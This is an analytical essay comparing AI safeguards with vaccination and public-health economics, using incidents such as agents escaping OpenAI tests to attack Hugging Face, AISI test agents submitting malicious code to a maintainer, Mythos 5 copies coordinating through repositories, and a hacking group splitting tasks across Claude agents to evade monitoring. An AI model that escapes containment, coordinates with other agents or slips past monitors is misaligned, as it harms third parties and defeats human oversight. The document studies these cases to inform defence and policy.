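AISI's containment was the safeguard that fell short. Everyone who would have installed the project's next version was at risk, and they were safe because someone they had probably never heard of read a proposed change carefully. This is the clearest case here of one person's care protecting people who did nothing themselves.

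This protection still differs from herd immunity. Within one project, the maintainer's review is a best-shot good, since a single good check protects every user. Across many projects, the weakest link matters more, because an agent that fails with one maintainer can approach another. If each of 20 maintainers catches such code 95% of the time, the chance that at least one lets it through is 64%. Maintainers are also badly placed to bear this burden, because many are unpaid, reading the code takes their time, and nearly all the benefit goes to users.

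In these tests, Anderson describes copies of Mythos 5 in separate runs that used public code repositories to coordinate and also used accounts that other agents had created. As with the Hugging Face attack, agents that look for such help may already be misbehaving.

### Harm without spread

In early 2026, attackers altered the software package for Cline, an AI coding agent, so that it installed another agent, OpenClaw, on about 4,000 machines. The owners hadn't asked for OpenClaw and may not have known they now had an agent to secure.

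Each machine received the package from the same source. As with the malicious skills in OpenClaw's marketplace, nothing had to pass from agent to agent, so in epidemic terms there were about 4,000 cases and an R0 of zero. A developer who checked packages before installing them would have protected only herself, while tighter control over who could publish the package, which only Cline's team could provide, would have protected everybody.

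An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 also involved no spread. The hacking group GTG-1002 directed several Claude agents and divided the work so that each part looked harmless. Anderson describes this as a failure of Anthropic's monitoring, which didn't detect the campaign from its separate parts. The harm fell on the organisations the group spied on. Wider adoption of safeguards among developers does matter here, because a group that one company shuts out can move to another company's model or to an open-weight one. An improvement at Anthropic would fully protect the targets only if the alternatives were equally hard to misuse or much less capable.

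| Case | Whose safeguard fell short | Who bore the harm or risk | Who was best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's, and to a lesser extent those of Hugging Face and its users | Hugging Face and one other service | OpenAI |
| AISI tests | AISI's | The maintainer and the project's users | AISI, then the maintainer |
| Cline package | Cline's | People who installed the package | Cline |
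| GTG-1002 | Anthropic's | The targets of the espionage | Anthropic, if the group had no good alternative |

Every case harmed third parties or put them at risk, and a single organisation in each case could have done most of what was needed to prevent it. These cases fit the comparison with car brakes better than the one with measles vaccines.

### Personas that people carry

Some chatbot users have reported AI personas that seem to spread with human help. In these reports, a chatbot takes on a distinctive, often mystical, character over a long conversation and encourages its user to share text that will bring out the character elsewhere. The user posts the text online, and other people paste it into their own chats. If this happens as described, people carry the persona between otherwise unconnected chats, as travellers carry a virus between towns.

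The evidence that these personas spread through shared text is weak. It comes mostly from posts by people who were already fascinated by them, and nobody has counted how many readers pasted in the text and got nothing. Similar personas could also appear without any copying, because millions of people talk to the same few models and a model may adopt the same character with many of them. A researcher could separate these explanations by giving the shared text to some new users and ordinary text of the same length to others. Without such a comparison, the posts show only that some users share prompts they find meaningful.

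If the spread is real, it mainly harms the users and, to a lesser extent, their families. The chatbot's developer is most able to act, since it can train a model not to adopt such characters or ask users to pass them on. Persuading readers not to copy the text would be much harder, because the people who copy it want to.

### Which incidents become public

Three of these four incidents involved a leading AI company's models, and the fourth involved a package with thousands of users. This could be because large organisations cause most of the trouble, or because their incidents are the ones people hear about.

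Suppose that in one year large laboratories have 10 incidents and publish 8, while small firms have 1,000 and only 5 become public. The laboratories would account for 62% of the published cases and 1% of the actual ones. These numbers are invented, but there are good reasons to expect a large gap between the two shares. OpenAI had detailed transcripts, a security team and outside investigators who used about $400,000 worth of computing on the analysis, whereas the bookkeeper may not have a log.

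An attack is also more likely to become public if the victim notices it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before OpenAI had detected anything. If the victim had been a dental practice with no security staff, the attack might have become public much later, or never.

Publication also depends on what a company chooses to share. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the company still hadn't disclosed everything. METR also acknowledges that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by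 their findings. Companies that don't investigate incidents have no embarrassing findings to publish, so the most open companies may look worst in the public record.

The published cases could also exaggerate the danger from ordinary products. In both the OpenAI and the AISI incidents, testers had asked the agents to attack software, which ordinary users wouldn't ask an email agent to do. OpenAI had also removed protections that its products have, and an unreleased research model powered about 95% of the attacking agents. A similar swarm of email agents is possible, but these incidents provide little evidence of how likely it is.

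Spread between small firms would be especially hard to detect. The bookkeeper would know only that her agent had sent some odd messages, and the dental practice only that it had received one. Finding the link would require comparing both firms' logs, which is currently nobody's job. The lack of reported outbreaks among email agents is therefore only weak evidence that there haven't been any. A developer that supplies agents to both firms could look for such links in its own records and publish the result even if it found none.

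## Comparing AI safeguards with vaccination, feature by feature

The comparison with vaccination combines several claims about how harm spreads and how protection works. Only some of them hold for AI agents, and each affects how many firms have to adopt a safeguard.

| Feature | Contagious disease | AI agents | Adopters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onward transmission | Each case can cause more | Happens in simulations; unknown for ordinary business email | Fewer than everyone, if the safeguard works well enough |
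| Fading protection | Immunity from some vaccines wanes | Filters age as attackers change their messages | More, and they have to keep renewing |
| Central updating | Every person needs a dose | A developer can update every hosted copy, but no downloaded ones | Sometimes only the developer |
| Shared weakness | People's immune systems vary | Many agents run the same model | More if all firms use one vulnerable model, fewer if they use several |
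| Choice of target | A virus doesn't choose | Attackers can look for the least protected firm | No number makes the remaining firms safe |
| Misuse without spread | No close counterpart | A determined misuser needs one unprotected model | Everyone |
| Resistance | Pathogens evolve | Attackers adapt on purpose, and agents may learn | Rises over time |

### What carries over

Simulated agents pass instructions to each other, as contagion requires. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can behave well on its own and still be easily led into harmful actions. In 20 scenarios, agents either started a normal task from scratch or were told to continue harmful work that another agent had apparently begun. Depending on the set-up, they took harmful actions in 0–5% of the normal tasks and 40–95% of the inherited ones.

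A clean record therefore doesn't show that a firm's agent can do without a safeguard. But the researchers measured only susceptibility, which is one of several conditions for an epidemic. They used a modified model to produce the harmful work, and they didn't observe harmful behavior spreading from one agent to the next.

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) finds that one very stubborn and persuasive agent can sway a whole group of agents that influence each other's opinions. Adding benign agents or increasing agents' resistance to their peers makes the group more secure. This resembles how vaccinated people protect others, but agents working on a joint answer probably influence each other more than agents that exchange invoices.

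AI safeguards, like vaccines, burden the people who adopt them, but the timing differs. A person bears most of the burden of a vaccine within a few days and can't undo the vaccination. The bookkeeper's filter burdens her every week, and she can cancel it at any time. Coverage of email filters could therefore collapse in a month, whereas vaccination coverage falls slowly when parents stop vaccinating, because children who are already vaccinated remain protected.

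Fading protection raises the coverage needed to end the spread. Suppose a filter stops 90% of malicious messages when it is new and loses ten percentage points a month until the firm updates it. If firms update every three months, at different times, their filters stop 75% of malicious messages on average. With an R0 of 3, the coverage needed then rises from 74% to 89%. If they update every six months, the average falls to 60%, and the spread continues even if every firm has the filter. These rates are invented, and there seem to be no measurements of how fast such filters lose their effect.

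### One update for every copy

People have to be vaccinated one at a time, but a developer that hosts an agent can change it for all its customers overnight. In this respect, a hosted agent is more like a water supply. *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (Dykstra and Yurcik, 2026) describes how the physician John Snow mapped cholera deaths in London in 1854 and found that they clustered around one pump. Local officials removed its handle, and the people who would have drunk from it didn't have to do anything.

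Central updating doesn't require every firm to use a hosted agent. The table below assumes that R0 is 3, that all firms mix evenly, that an update protects all hosted agents with 90% efficacy, and that firms running their own agents can get the same safeguard.

| Firms with a hosted agent | Share of the other firms that must adopt the safeguard |
|---|---|
| 0% | 74% |
| 30% | 63% |
| 50% | 48% |
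| 70% | 14% |
| 75% or more | None |

If 16 of the 21 firms in the town used hosted agents, the other five could free ride on the developer's work, but this would hardly matter.

Software that each operator has to update is more like a vaccine. *Protecting shared information in networks* (De Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of WannaCry, malicious software that locked about 200,000 computers in 2017. A simple patch would have protected them, but their operators hadn't installed it in time.

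Central control also makes mistakes more widespread. A spoiled batch of vaccine affects patients at some clinics, whereas a faulty update could weaken every hosted agent at once. A developer can reduce this danger by updating a few customers first, but this leaves the rest unprotected for longer.

Open-weight models are different because a developer can publish an improved version but can't change the copies people have already downloaded. An honest firm that runs such a copy faces the same choice as a person deciding whether to get vaccinated, since it gets the improvement only if it installs it. A fraudster will keep the old copy on purpose, and that copy is like tetanus in the soil, which stays there however many people get vaccinated. He can also test planted instructions on it as often as he likes without anybody seeing the failures, and then send the best one to firms that run the same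 model.

### One weakness in every copy

Farmers who plant a single crop, a monoculture, risk losing the whole harvest to one disease. Computer scientists borrowed the word for networks in which most machines run the same software, and later for groups of organisations that rely on the same algorithm.

If each model has a 10% chance in a given year of a weakness that lets an attacker compromise every copy, 21 firms that all use one model have a 90% chance of no failures and a 10% chance of all failing together. If they use 21 different models with unrelated weaknesses, at least one firm fails in 89% of years, but it is practically impossible for all of them to fail in the same year. The expected number of failures is 2.1 either way. Sharing one model is worse if the damage grows faster than the number of failures, which seems likely because the town can manage for a week without its joinery,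 but not without every supplier, bookkeeper and dentist at once.

Variety among models can also stop a message from spreading. In the earlier example, a compromised agent wrote to 20 others and had a 0.15 chance of compromising each, so R0 was 3. Now suppose the message works on only one model, and the town's firms are divided evenly among three. Each compromised agent then writes to only six others that run its model, so it compromises 0.9 agents on average and the chain tends to die out. This has the same effect as giving 14 of the 20 a perfect filter, without anyone having to buy one.

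The laboratory evidence supports this only for some messages. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' coding project, the idea of AI dominance spread only with some models, but milder ideas spread with nearly all of them. Models from different companies may share weaknesses because the companies train them on similar text by similar methods.

Using a variety of models isn't always safer. If one model resists nearly all attacks and the others don't, the town is better off if every firm uses the resistant one. A monoculture also makes central updates more effective, since one fix reaches everybody. Whether this outweighs the risk of a shared weakness depends largely on whether the developer finds the weakness before an attacker does and, if not, how quickly it responds.

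### Attackers who choose their targets

Car theft provides some of the best evidence on how private protection affects other people when criminals can choose their victims. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car, which the police switch on after a theft to find the car. It doesn't make that car less likely to be stolen, because thieves can't tell which cars have it. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) found that Lojack's arrival in American cities was associated with a sharp fall in car theft. They estimate that in high-crime areas one more device brought society benefits worth up to 15 times its cost, and that the buyers got less than a tenth of the total benefit.

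NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the study, reports that every three devices in a central city prevented about one theft a year. It also reports that theft fell by 50% in Boston and by almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach after Lojack arrived, although other changes may have contributed to those declines. So even without contagion, a safeguard can be a large public good that the market supplies far too little of.

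Lojack had a different effect in Mexico, where Ford installed it in certain models in four states and advertised the fact, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, compared thefts before and after, allowing for local trends. Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 cars a year, but thefts of the same models in states without Lojack rose by about 22, so roughly a fifth of the prevented thefts moved to other states. He found no clear sign that thieves switched to other models.

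For the town, this suggests that if the bookkeeper advertises her filter with a badge on her website, attackers might turn to the joinery, while a filter that nobody knows about might protect both. Secrecy conflicts with the idea that firms could refuse to deal with partners that lack a safeguard, because they would need to know who has one. Firms could tell their regular customers privately, which would give attackers less information.

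Email attacks differ from car theft in ways that weaken both effects. A thief can steal only one car at a time, but an attacker can send the same message to 21 firms as easily as to one, so he doesn't need to choose between them. Displacement matters mainly for attacks that take work, such as studying the bookkeeper's clients before writing to her. A hidden filter may also deter nobody if it just deletes the message. Lojack made theft riskier and less profitable. According to NBER, the arrest rate was three times as high for stolen cars that had it, and it led the police to 53 workshops in Los Angeles that stripped stolen cars for parts. A filter would come closer to Lojack's effect if it reported each attack to the developer, which could then block the attacker everywhere.

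When attackers choose their targets, firms may buy too much protection. Suppose an attacker will strike one of two firms and picks the less protected one, or tosses a coin if both are equally protected. A successful attack costs its victim $1,000. A filter costs $300 and cuts the attacker's chance of success from 100% to 80%.

- If neither firm buys the filter, each expects to lose $500.
- If only one buys it, the attacker goes to the other, which loses $1,000. The buyer pays $300 and loses nothing more.
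- If both buy it, each pays $300 and expects to lose $400, for a total of $700.

Each firm does better by buying the safeguard, whatever the other does, but when both buy it, both end up $200 worse off than if neither had. Most of their spending goes toward diverting the attack to the other firm.

The result changes if each firm holds copies of the other's records, so that a successful attack on either costs each firm $1,000. Diverting the attacker to the other firm then doesn't help. If the filter's price falls to $150, both firms would be better off if both bought it, because each would bear $950 instead of $1,000. But a firm that buys it alone gets no benefit, so both may go without.

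De Witte and colleagues show this pattern in a more general model, in which firms in a network share documents and an attacker steals everything stored at one firm. If the attacker strikes at random, firms always invest too little in security, because each bears only part of the loss that its security prevents. A firm that holds documents from four others as well as its own, for example, bears only a fifth of that loss. If the attacker picks a target strategically, firms invest too much when they share little and too little when they share a lot. One earlier paper they discuss recommends taxing security instead of subsidising it. The bookkeeper holds many other people's records, so she probably invests too little.

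Targeting also means that unprotected firms don't get the kind of protection that herd immunity gives unvaccinated people. If an attacker can work on only one firm at a time and 20 of 21 firms have visible protection, the last firm is in more danger than it was before the others were protected.

### When one unprotected system is enough

Many harms from AI don't involve a compromised agent. A person who wants help with fraud can ask a model for it, and he needs only one that will comply. Suppose 20 models could write convincing fake invoices and 19 of them refuse, which is 95% coverage. If a perfectly protective vaccine had the same coverage against an infection with an R0 of 3, each case would cause an average of 0.15 new ones. How much the refusals reduce misuse depends on how many models people are willing to try.

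| Models the misuser tries | Misusers stopped when 19 of 20 models refuse |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | None |

This assumes that misusers try models at random, but they can ask each other which one will help them, so even an impatient misuser may find it immediately. Market share is an even more misleading measure of coverage, because the unprotected model might have 1% of ordinary customers and nearly all the fraudsters.

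Safeguards used by potential victims therefore also help. The wholesaler's check on incoming invoices works the same way whichever model wrote a fake invoice, and its value to him doesn't depend on what 20 developers decide.

### Resistance

A vaccine can sometimes help a dangerous pathogen spread. *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens* (Read, Baigent and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with Marek's disease, a viral infection of chickens. The vaccine in the study keeps birds alive but doesn't stop them from catching the virus or passing it on.

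The researchers infected groups of ten chickens and housed each group with ten healthy, unvaccinated ones. The two deadliest strains killed all the unvaccinated infected birds within ten days, before they had shed much virus, and none of their companions caught it. Vaccinated birds infected with the same strains survived for 30 days or more, and all their companions became infected and died.

This is strong evidence that such a vaccine can let very lethal strains spread. It doesn't show that vaccination caused those strains to evolve, and Read and colleagues say the cause may never be known. Flocks also became more crowded and more genetically similar over the same decades, among many other changes in poultry farming.

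Other research suggests that the danger is limited. The review *Livestock disease resilience* describes experiments in which unvaccinated birds infected by vaccinated birds were less likely to fall ill and also shed less virus. *Pathogen transmission from vaccinated hosts can cause dose-dependent reduction in virulence* attributes such benefits to the smaller dose that vaccinated birds pass on. The results may differ because of the strain. If a strain would normally kill its host before it could spread, vaccination helps it spread by keeping the host alive. If the host would have lived long enough anyway, the main effect of vaccination is to reduce the dose passed on.

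Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which ‘imperfect vaccines’ encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, find no sign of a major increase in virulence after almost a century of human vaccines, though whooping cough is possibly a minor exception. They distinguish two ways a virus can respond to a vaccine. It can change so that immunity from the vaccine no longer recognises it, which leaves unvaccinated people no worse off. Or it can grow faster to make up for the vaccine's effect, which makes it more dangerous to the unvaccinated.

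Attackers who write to email agents could respond either way. Rewording a message to get past a filter makes the filter less useful but doesn't hurt firms that never had one. Writing a more persuasive message might hurt those firms a great deal, since a message that sways a well-defended agent may work even better on an undefended one. Nobody seems to have tested this.

The chicken result may have a counterpart in safeguards that hide the symptoms of an attack. Suppose a message contains a planted instruction that makes an agent delete files and forward the message, compromising 0.8 other agents a day. The owner notices the missing files and shuts the agent down after one day, so R0 is 0.8 and the spread dies out. A safeguard that blocks the deletions and half of the forwarding would cut the rate to 0.4 agents a day, but if the owner then took five days to notice anything, R0 would rise to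 2. This is conjecture, but it gives a reason to prefer safeguards that block forwarding completely or alert the owner when they block something.

Chassang compares rogue agents to bacteria. Antibiotic doses too low to stop bacteria favour the resistant ones, and bacteria can pass resistance to each other, even across species. He argues that an uncontained agent that repeatedly meets weak safeguards can similarly learn to get round them and spread the technique through files, prompts or code. Laboratories that test agents under weak security would then harm everyone else. He proposes tracking down whatever a rogue agent has written, independent oversight of experiments that look for ways past safeguards, and keeping some capable models out of general use so that other agents can't adapt to them.

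The evidence about bacteria is solid, but the extension to AI is an analogy that Chassang's farming simulations didn't test. The Hugging Face attack fits the analogy loosely, since agents had a new message board the day after OpenAI restarted its tests. But the new agents may have found their way out without learning from the earlier ones. Later agents can learn from a failed attempt only if some record of it survives or the developer trains a model on it. Chassang's warning applies almost literally if a developer rewards a model in training for tasks it completed by evading a safeguard.

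Oversight of such experiments would also have a drawback. Papadopoulos and colleagues had to try to defeat their protective warning to find out how well it held up. Without such attempts, firms would have to take a vendor's word for how well a filter works.

### Whether public health is a good model

Dykstra and Yurcik want the US government to organise computer security the way it organises public health, with standard data, tests of what works and coordinated responses. They note that American life expectancy has risen by more than 30 years since 1900 and attribute about 25 of those years to public health. In their view, security is a public good that markets undersupply, so governments must step in as they did with vaccines and sanitation.

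The public health record shows what this kind of organisation achieved against disease, but it is weaker evidence about opponents who read the published guidance and change their methods. Dykstra and Yurcik also argue that an organisation that hardens its systems helps everyone else, because attackers must develop new capabilities. But an attacker who builds a better tool to break into a bank can also use it against a joinery firm, and one who gives up on the bank may attack the joinery firm instead.

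Email authentication is one of their more convincing examples. It lets a recipient's system check that a message comes from the domain it claims. If the bookkeeper sets it up, her clients receive fewer forged emails in her name, even if they have paid nothing. But it wouldn't stop a compromised agent from writing to them through her real account.

They complain mainly that computer security lacks the defined population, reliable measures of outcomes, and knowledge of how threats spread that epidemiologists rely on. AI safety does somewhat better on some of these, mostly where one company hosts the agents.

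For AI safeguards, it is unclear what to count as the population. Security researchers already disagree about whether to count users, devices, accounts or organisations. AI adds models, copies, agents and conversations, and a single model can run as thousands of agents that exist for an hour. A developer knows how many accounts use its hosted agent, but nobody has that figure for OpenClaw.

Outcomes are just as unclear. Dykstra and Yurcik say that nobody knows how many data breaches happened last year, because organisations define them differently and many go unnoticed or unreported. Counts of AI incidents have the same problems. A developer that hosts its own models can search its logs for signs of compromised agents, which most software makers can't do, but it would have to decide what counts as compromised, and outsiders would have to trust its figures.

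AI researchers may have an advantage in tracing how threats spread. Agents communicate largely in text, so an investigator with logs from both the sending and receiving firms could often see which message an agent received and what it did next. Researchers have also measured transmission rates in simulations, but no one has published a rate for real business email. Some routes are also easy to overlook. Wu, Ying and colleagues found that two software containers, which testers might assume were isolated, could exchange messages over a default network connection.

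Technicians can investigate a compromised computer, wipe it and start again, which Dykstra and Yurcik see as an advantage over medicine. This makes controlled trials easier. Agents are at least as easy to reset, since a developer can restore one to an earlier state in seconds. But the people agents harm don't recover so easily; restoring the bookkeeper's agent, for example, would not get her client's tax records back.

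## Evidence on what raises the use of safeguards

Firms go without safeguards for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. A business owner who has never heard of prompt injection won't apply for a subsidy on filters, and a leaflet explaining the danger won't persuade one who knows about it but would rather rely on his neighbours' filters.

| Why firms lack a safeguard | What should help | What probably won't |
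|---|---|---|
| They don't know about the danger or never change the settings | Safe defaults, warnings they can't miss | Payments they have to apply for |
| Each would adopt if the others did (Safeguard A at $60) | A common standard, conditional promises, a temporary subsidy | Praising the few who adopt alone |
| Each gains by leaving it to the others (Safeguard B) | Payment, a legal duty, liability | Telling them that most neighbours already have it |
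| It costs more than it is worth to everyone together | A cheaper safeguard | Compulsion |

### The limits of payment schemes

The textbook remedy for free riding is to pay those who protect others and charge those who benefit. In *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2015) prove that no such scheme can always achieve three things at once: the best level of protection for the group, voluntary participation by every member, and a budget that needs no outside money.

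A version of one of their examples shows why. Suppose the wholesaler exchanges mail with three suppliers that never write to each other. Protection that the wholesaler buys helps all four firms, while protection that a supplier buys helps only that supplier and the wholesaler. A unit of protection costs $1,000, and a firm's expected loss is $1,000 divided by the number of units that help it.

Without a scheme, the wholesaler buys one unit and the suppliers buy none. Each firm expects to lose $1,000, and the total cost, including the unit, is $5,000. If the wholesaler bought two units, each firm would expect to lose only $500 and the total would fall to $4,000, the lowest possible. But the wholesaler would then bear $2,500 instead of $2,000, so it wants at least $500 in total from the suppliers. They can easily afford this, since each saves $500.

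A supplier can refuse to join and still benefit. If one drops out, the other three firms still do best by having the wholesaler buy about 1.73 units, which leaves the dropout with an expected loss of $577. Staying in the scheme therefore saves a supplier only $77, which is the most it will pay. Together, the three suppliers will pay at most $232, which is $268 too little.

A government could add the missing $268, which would be worthwhile because the scheme saves $1,000. It could also make the scheme compulsory and charge each supplier $167, and all three would still be much better off than with no scheme. The firms might instead agree to cancel the scheme if anyone refuses, but that threat is hard to believe because the remaining three would gain by carrying on.

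Payment schemes sometimes work. In Naghizadeh and Liu's simulations, some users join willingly because they would have to buy a lot of protection for themselves if they stayed out. When protection depends roughly on the weakest member, a scheme can meet all three conditions in a small enough group, but not in a large one.

The underlying difficulty is that nobody can stop a dropout from benefiting. An organiser who can exclude people can charge them more, which suggests tying shared protection to something a firm can lose, such as access to a marketplace or a mail service.

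### Safeguards that are on by default

Making a safeguard the default removes the need to persuade people to turn it on. In 2021, Google began switching on two-step verification, its version of two-factor authentication, for people who hadn't asked for it. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reports that Google had enrolled over 150 million people and that the number of compromised accounts among them had fallen by 50%.

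This is good evidence that a default can greatly raise coverage, although Kim doesn't report how many people later switched it off. The evidence on efficacy is weaker. Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* points out that Google didn't disclose the number of compromised accounts. 9to5Google quotes the company as comparing these users with "those not enrolled". According to HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts Led To 50 Percent* (2022), Google enrolled only accounts with suitable settings, and their owners may already have been more careful than other people.

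Even if the 50% figure is right, a safeguard this effective couldn't end a spread with an R0 of 3, because each case would still cause 1.5 others at full coverage. Google published nothing about whether the friends and colleagues of enrolled users received fewer malicious messages, so its figure covers only the private benefit.

The method transfers well to hosted agents, because their developer can change every copy at once. It transfers less well to OpenClaw, where the project can set safe defaults for new installations but can't make owners keep them. The method's success will also depend on how annoying the safeguard is, and two-step verification takes most people only a few seconds now and then.

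### Warnings and quarantine

Internet providers have tried to get customers to clean up devices that threaten other people. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, ran a randomised trial among customers of a European provider who had devices infected with Mirai, malicious software that spreads among internet-connected equipment such as cameras. The provider quarantined some customers, who could then reach only 41 approved websites and saw a page of instructions when they tried to browse. Others received the instructions only by email, and a third group heard nothing for two weeks.

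| Treatment | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Emails had no detectable effect. Quarantine clearly helped, with an 18-point gain over no notice, but the groups were small and a rough 95% interval for the gain runs from 2 to 34 points. Most devices recovered even without a notice, partly because restarting a device removes Mirai.

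Restarting a device doesn't fix the weakness that let Mirai in, and devices in the researchers' laboratory were reinfected within minutes. Yet only 5% of the 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the trial were reinfected in the following five months. Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation for the low reinfection rate. Many customers had misunderstood the problem, and some ran antivirus software on a PC to remove malware from a different device.

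Quarantine makes people see the warning and also gives them a reason to act on it. The trial can't separate these effects, so it doesn't show whether the emails failed because customers didn't read them or because they didn't care. If customers didn't read them, a warning that blocks the screen might work as well as cutting people off.

A developer could similarly suspend a compromised agent until its owner had dealt with the problem. Quarantine cut the median length of an infection from 66 hours to 26. If suspension cut the average time an agent stayed compromised by the same proportion, an R0 of 3 would fall to about 1.2, and the coverage needed to end the spread would fall from 67% to about 15%.

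There are two reasons to expect less than this. First, the provider had to find infected devices before it could quarantine anyone, and on a typical day its data feed showed only about a tenth of the infected devices that the researchers could see by other means. Second, Mirai infections lasted for days, but a planted instruction could pass through the whole town in minutes, long before anyone suspended an agent.

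Providers also have little reason to do this work on a large scale, according to Çetin and colleagues. Noroozian's *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* likewise concludes that quarantine works but is costly. The provider in the trial didn't quarantine customers of its cheaper brand or its business customers, and the median infection among the businesses lasted 198 hours. The provider pays for the staff who handle complaints, while much of the benefit goes to people on other networks, so quarantine can overcome customers' free riding without overcoming the provider's.

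### Recommendations and mandates

*Effectiveness of Vaccination Recommendations versus Mandates* (Lawler, 2017) compares hepatitis A vaccination in areas of the United States that only recommended the vaccine with areas that required it for childcare or kindergarten. Recommendations raised vaccination among young children by at least 20 percentage points, and mandates added about 8 more. Hepatitis A also became rarer in the population as a whole.

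The large effect of recommendations alone suggests that many parents of unvaccinated children weren't free riding. Doctors had probably never offered the vaccine to some of them. If operators are in the same position, a recommended setting that every supplier adopts could raise the use of safeguards more than a fine would.

The size of the effect may not carry over to AI safeguards, though. Paediatricians see most young children and can act on a recommendation, while nobody regularly examines a joiner's email agent. Childcare centres can also check vaccination records. A bank or large customer could similarly demand proof of a safeguard, but it would need a reliable way to check that the firm hadn't later switched the safeguard off.

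### Laws, promises and insurance

Existing rules for AI mostly concern developers, or operators whose systems make decisions with serious consequences for people.

| Measure | Whom it concerns | Is it binding? | Measured effect on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator duties for high-risk systems in the EU AI Act | Operators | Yes, but not until the end of 2027 at the earliest | None possible yet |
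| White House accord of September 2026 | Leading AI companies | No | None yet |
| Insurance exclusions for AI | Operators and other policyholders | Only through the insurance contract | None known |

The EU's AI Act calls operators "deployers". A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the developer's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. An amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

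These duties would do little in the case of the town's email, because agents that answer customers, unlike those that rank job applicants, generally aren't high-risk systems. Logs would help an investigator trace a malicious message from firm to firm, but few of the firms it passed through would be required to keep them.

The White House accord asks companies for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on September 29, 2026, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Like any voluntary promise, it may reassure developers that want to be careful but does little to restrain one that would gain by breaking it.

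Insurers could reward safeguards by charging protected firms less, as long as they can tell which firms are protected. Some are withdrawing coverage instead. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms, to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion gives the bookkeeper a stronger reason to avoid claims, since she would have to pay them herself. But if her agent leaks a client's records and she can't pay, the client bears the loss.

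### Whether users' trust can discipline developers

Users could also make developers and regulators more careful by refusing to use AI they have no reason to trust. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) studies this with an evolutionary model in which successful strategies spread within groups of users, developers and regulators. Users decide whether to adopt a system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules.

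A related paper, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), sets out the payoffs for a version of the game that language models play. A user gains *b* from a safe system and *ε*·*b* from an unsafe one, where *ε* is at most 1 and can be negative. If a share *q* of developers comply with the rules, adopting a system is worth

*b*·[*q* + (1 − *q*)·*ε*]

to the average user. If *ε* is −2, users should adopt only when more than two thirds of developers comply, and this puts pressure on developers. But if *ε* is 0.2, users gain by adopting even when no developer complies.

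An email agent could easily have a positive *ε*. If it saves the bookkeeper ten hours a week and harms only the dental practice, she has good reason to keep using it. Users' distrust can therefore pressure developers to reduce harm to users, but it does little to reduce harm to third parties.

Regulators also need a reason to enforce the rules. Suppose strict enforcement costs a regulator $3 million a year, and the regulator gains the equivalent of $5 million when people adopt AI. If users adopt it anyway, a lenient regulator gains $3 million more than a strict one. If they adopt it only where they know the regulator is strict, a strict regulator gains $2 million and a lenient one gains nothing. *Trust AI Regulation?* finds that such conditional trust can lead to effective regulation and safe products, unless enforcement costs too much, which in this example means more than $5 million.

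The paper also considers governments that reward good regulators directly. These rewards produce some safe development and some trust, provided the systems aren't too risky for users.

These models show what could happen if users respond to good information, but they include no data on real users. Few joiners could name the regulator of their email agent, let alone say how strict it is. Trust also changes with experience. *Trust or Check?* (2026) criticises earlier models for treating trust as a single decision to adopt, and instead studies repeated dealings between users and developers. It warns that the incentives on both sides can allow AI companies to shift growing risks onto users. After a run of good results, for example, the bookkeeper might stop checking her agent's messages shortly before an update makes it less safe.

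### Coordination between developers

Leading developers publish policies on what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that these policies concentrate on preventing failures and leave out how developers, cloud companies and governments would work together if one happened. Preparing for failure is also a public good, because everyone benefits when a developer keeps staff and equipment ready for an emergency, but that developer pays for them.

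Uncertainty makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players could avert a catastrophe if their combined contributions were large enough. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. AI developers face similar uncertainty, since they disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and don't know how their rivals would react to a warning.

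Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as one in which a model copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself further. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and the participants would rehearse their plans.

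Public health and nuclear safety provide the model for this. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain health emergencies within a set time, and nuclear authorities share a scale for the severity of accidents. These arrangements let people respond without first having to agree on terms or work out whom to call.

A registry would mostly help with coordination. Publishing plans might be enough if each developer would pause testing as long as the others did. But if each would rather let the others pause, it would have little reason to follow its published plan. Mengesha therefore suggests adding bonds that a company would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met, and rewards for good plans, such as access to public computing power.

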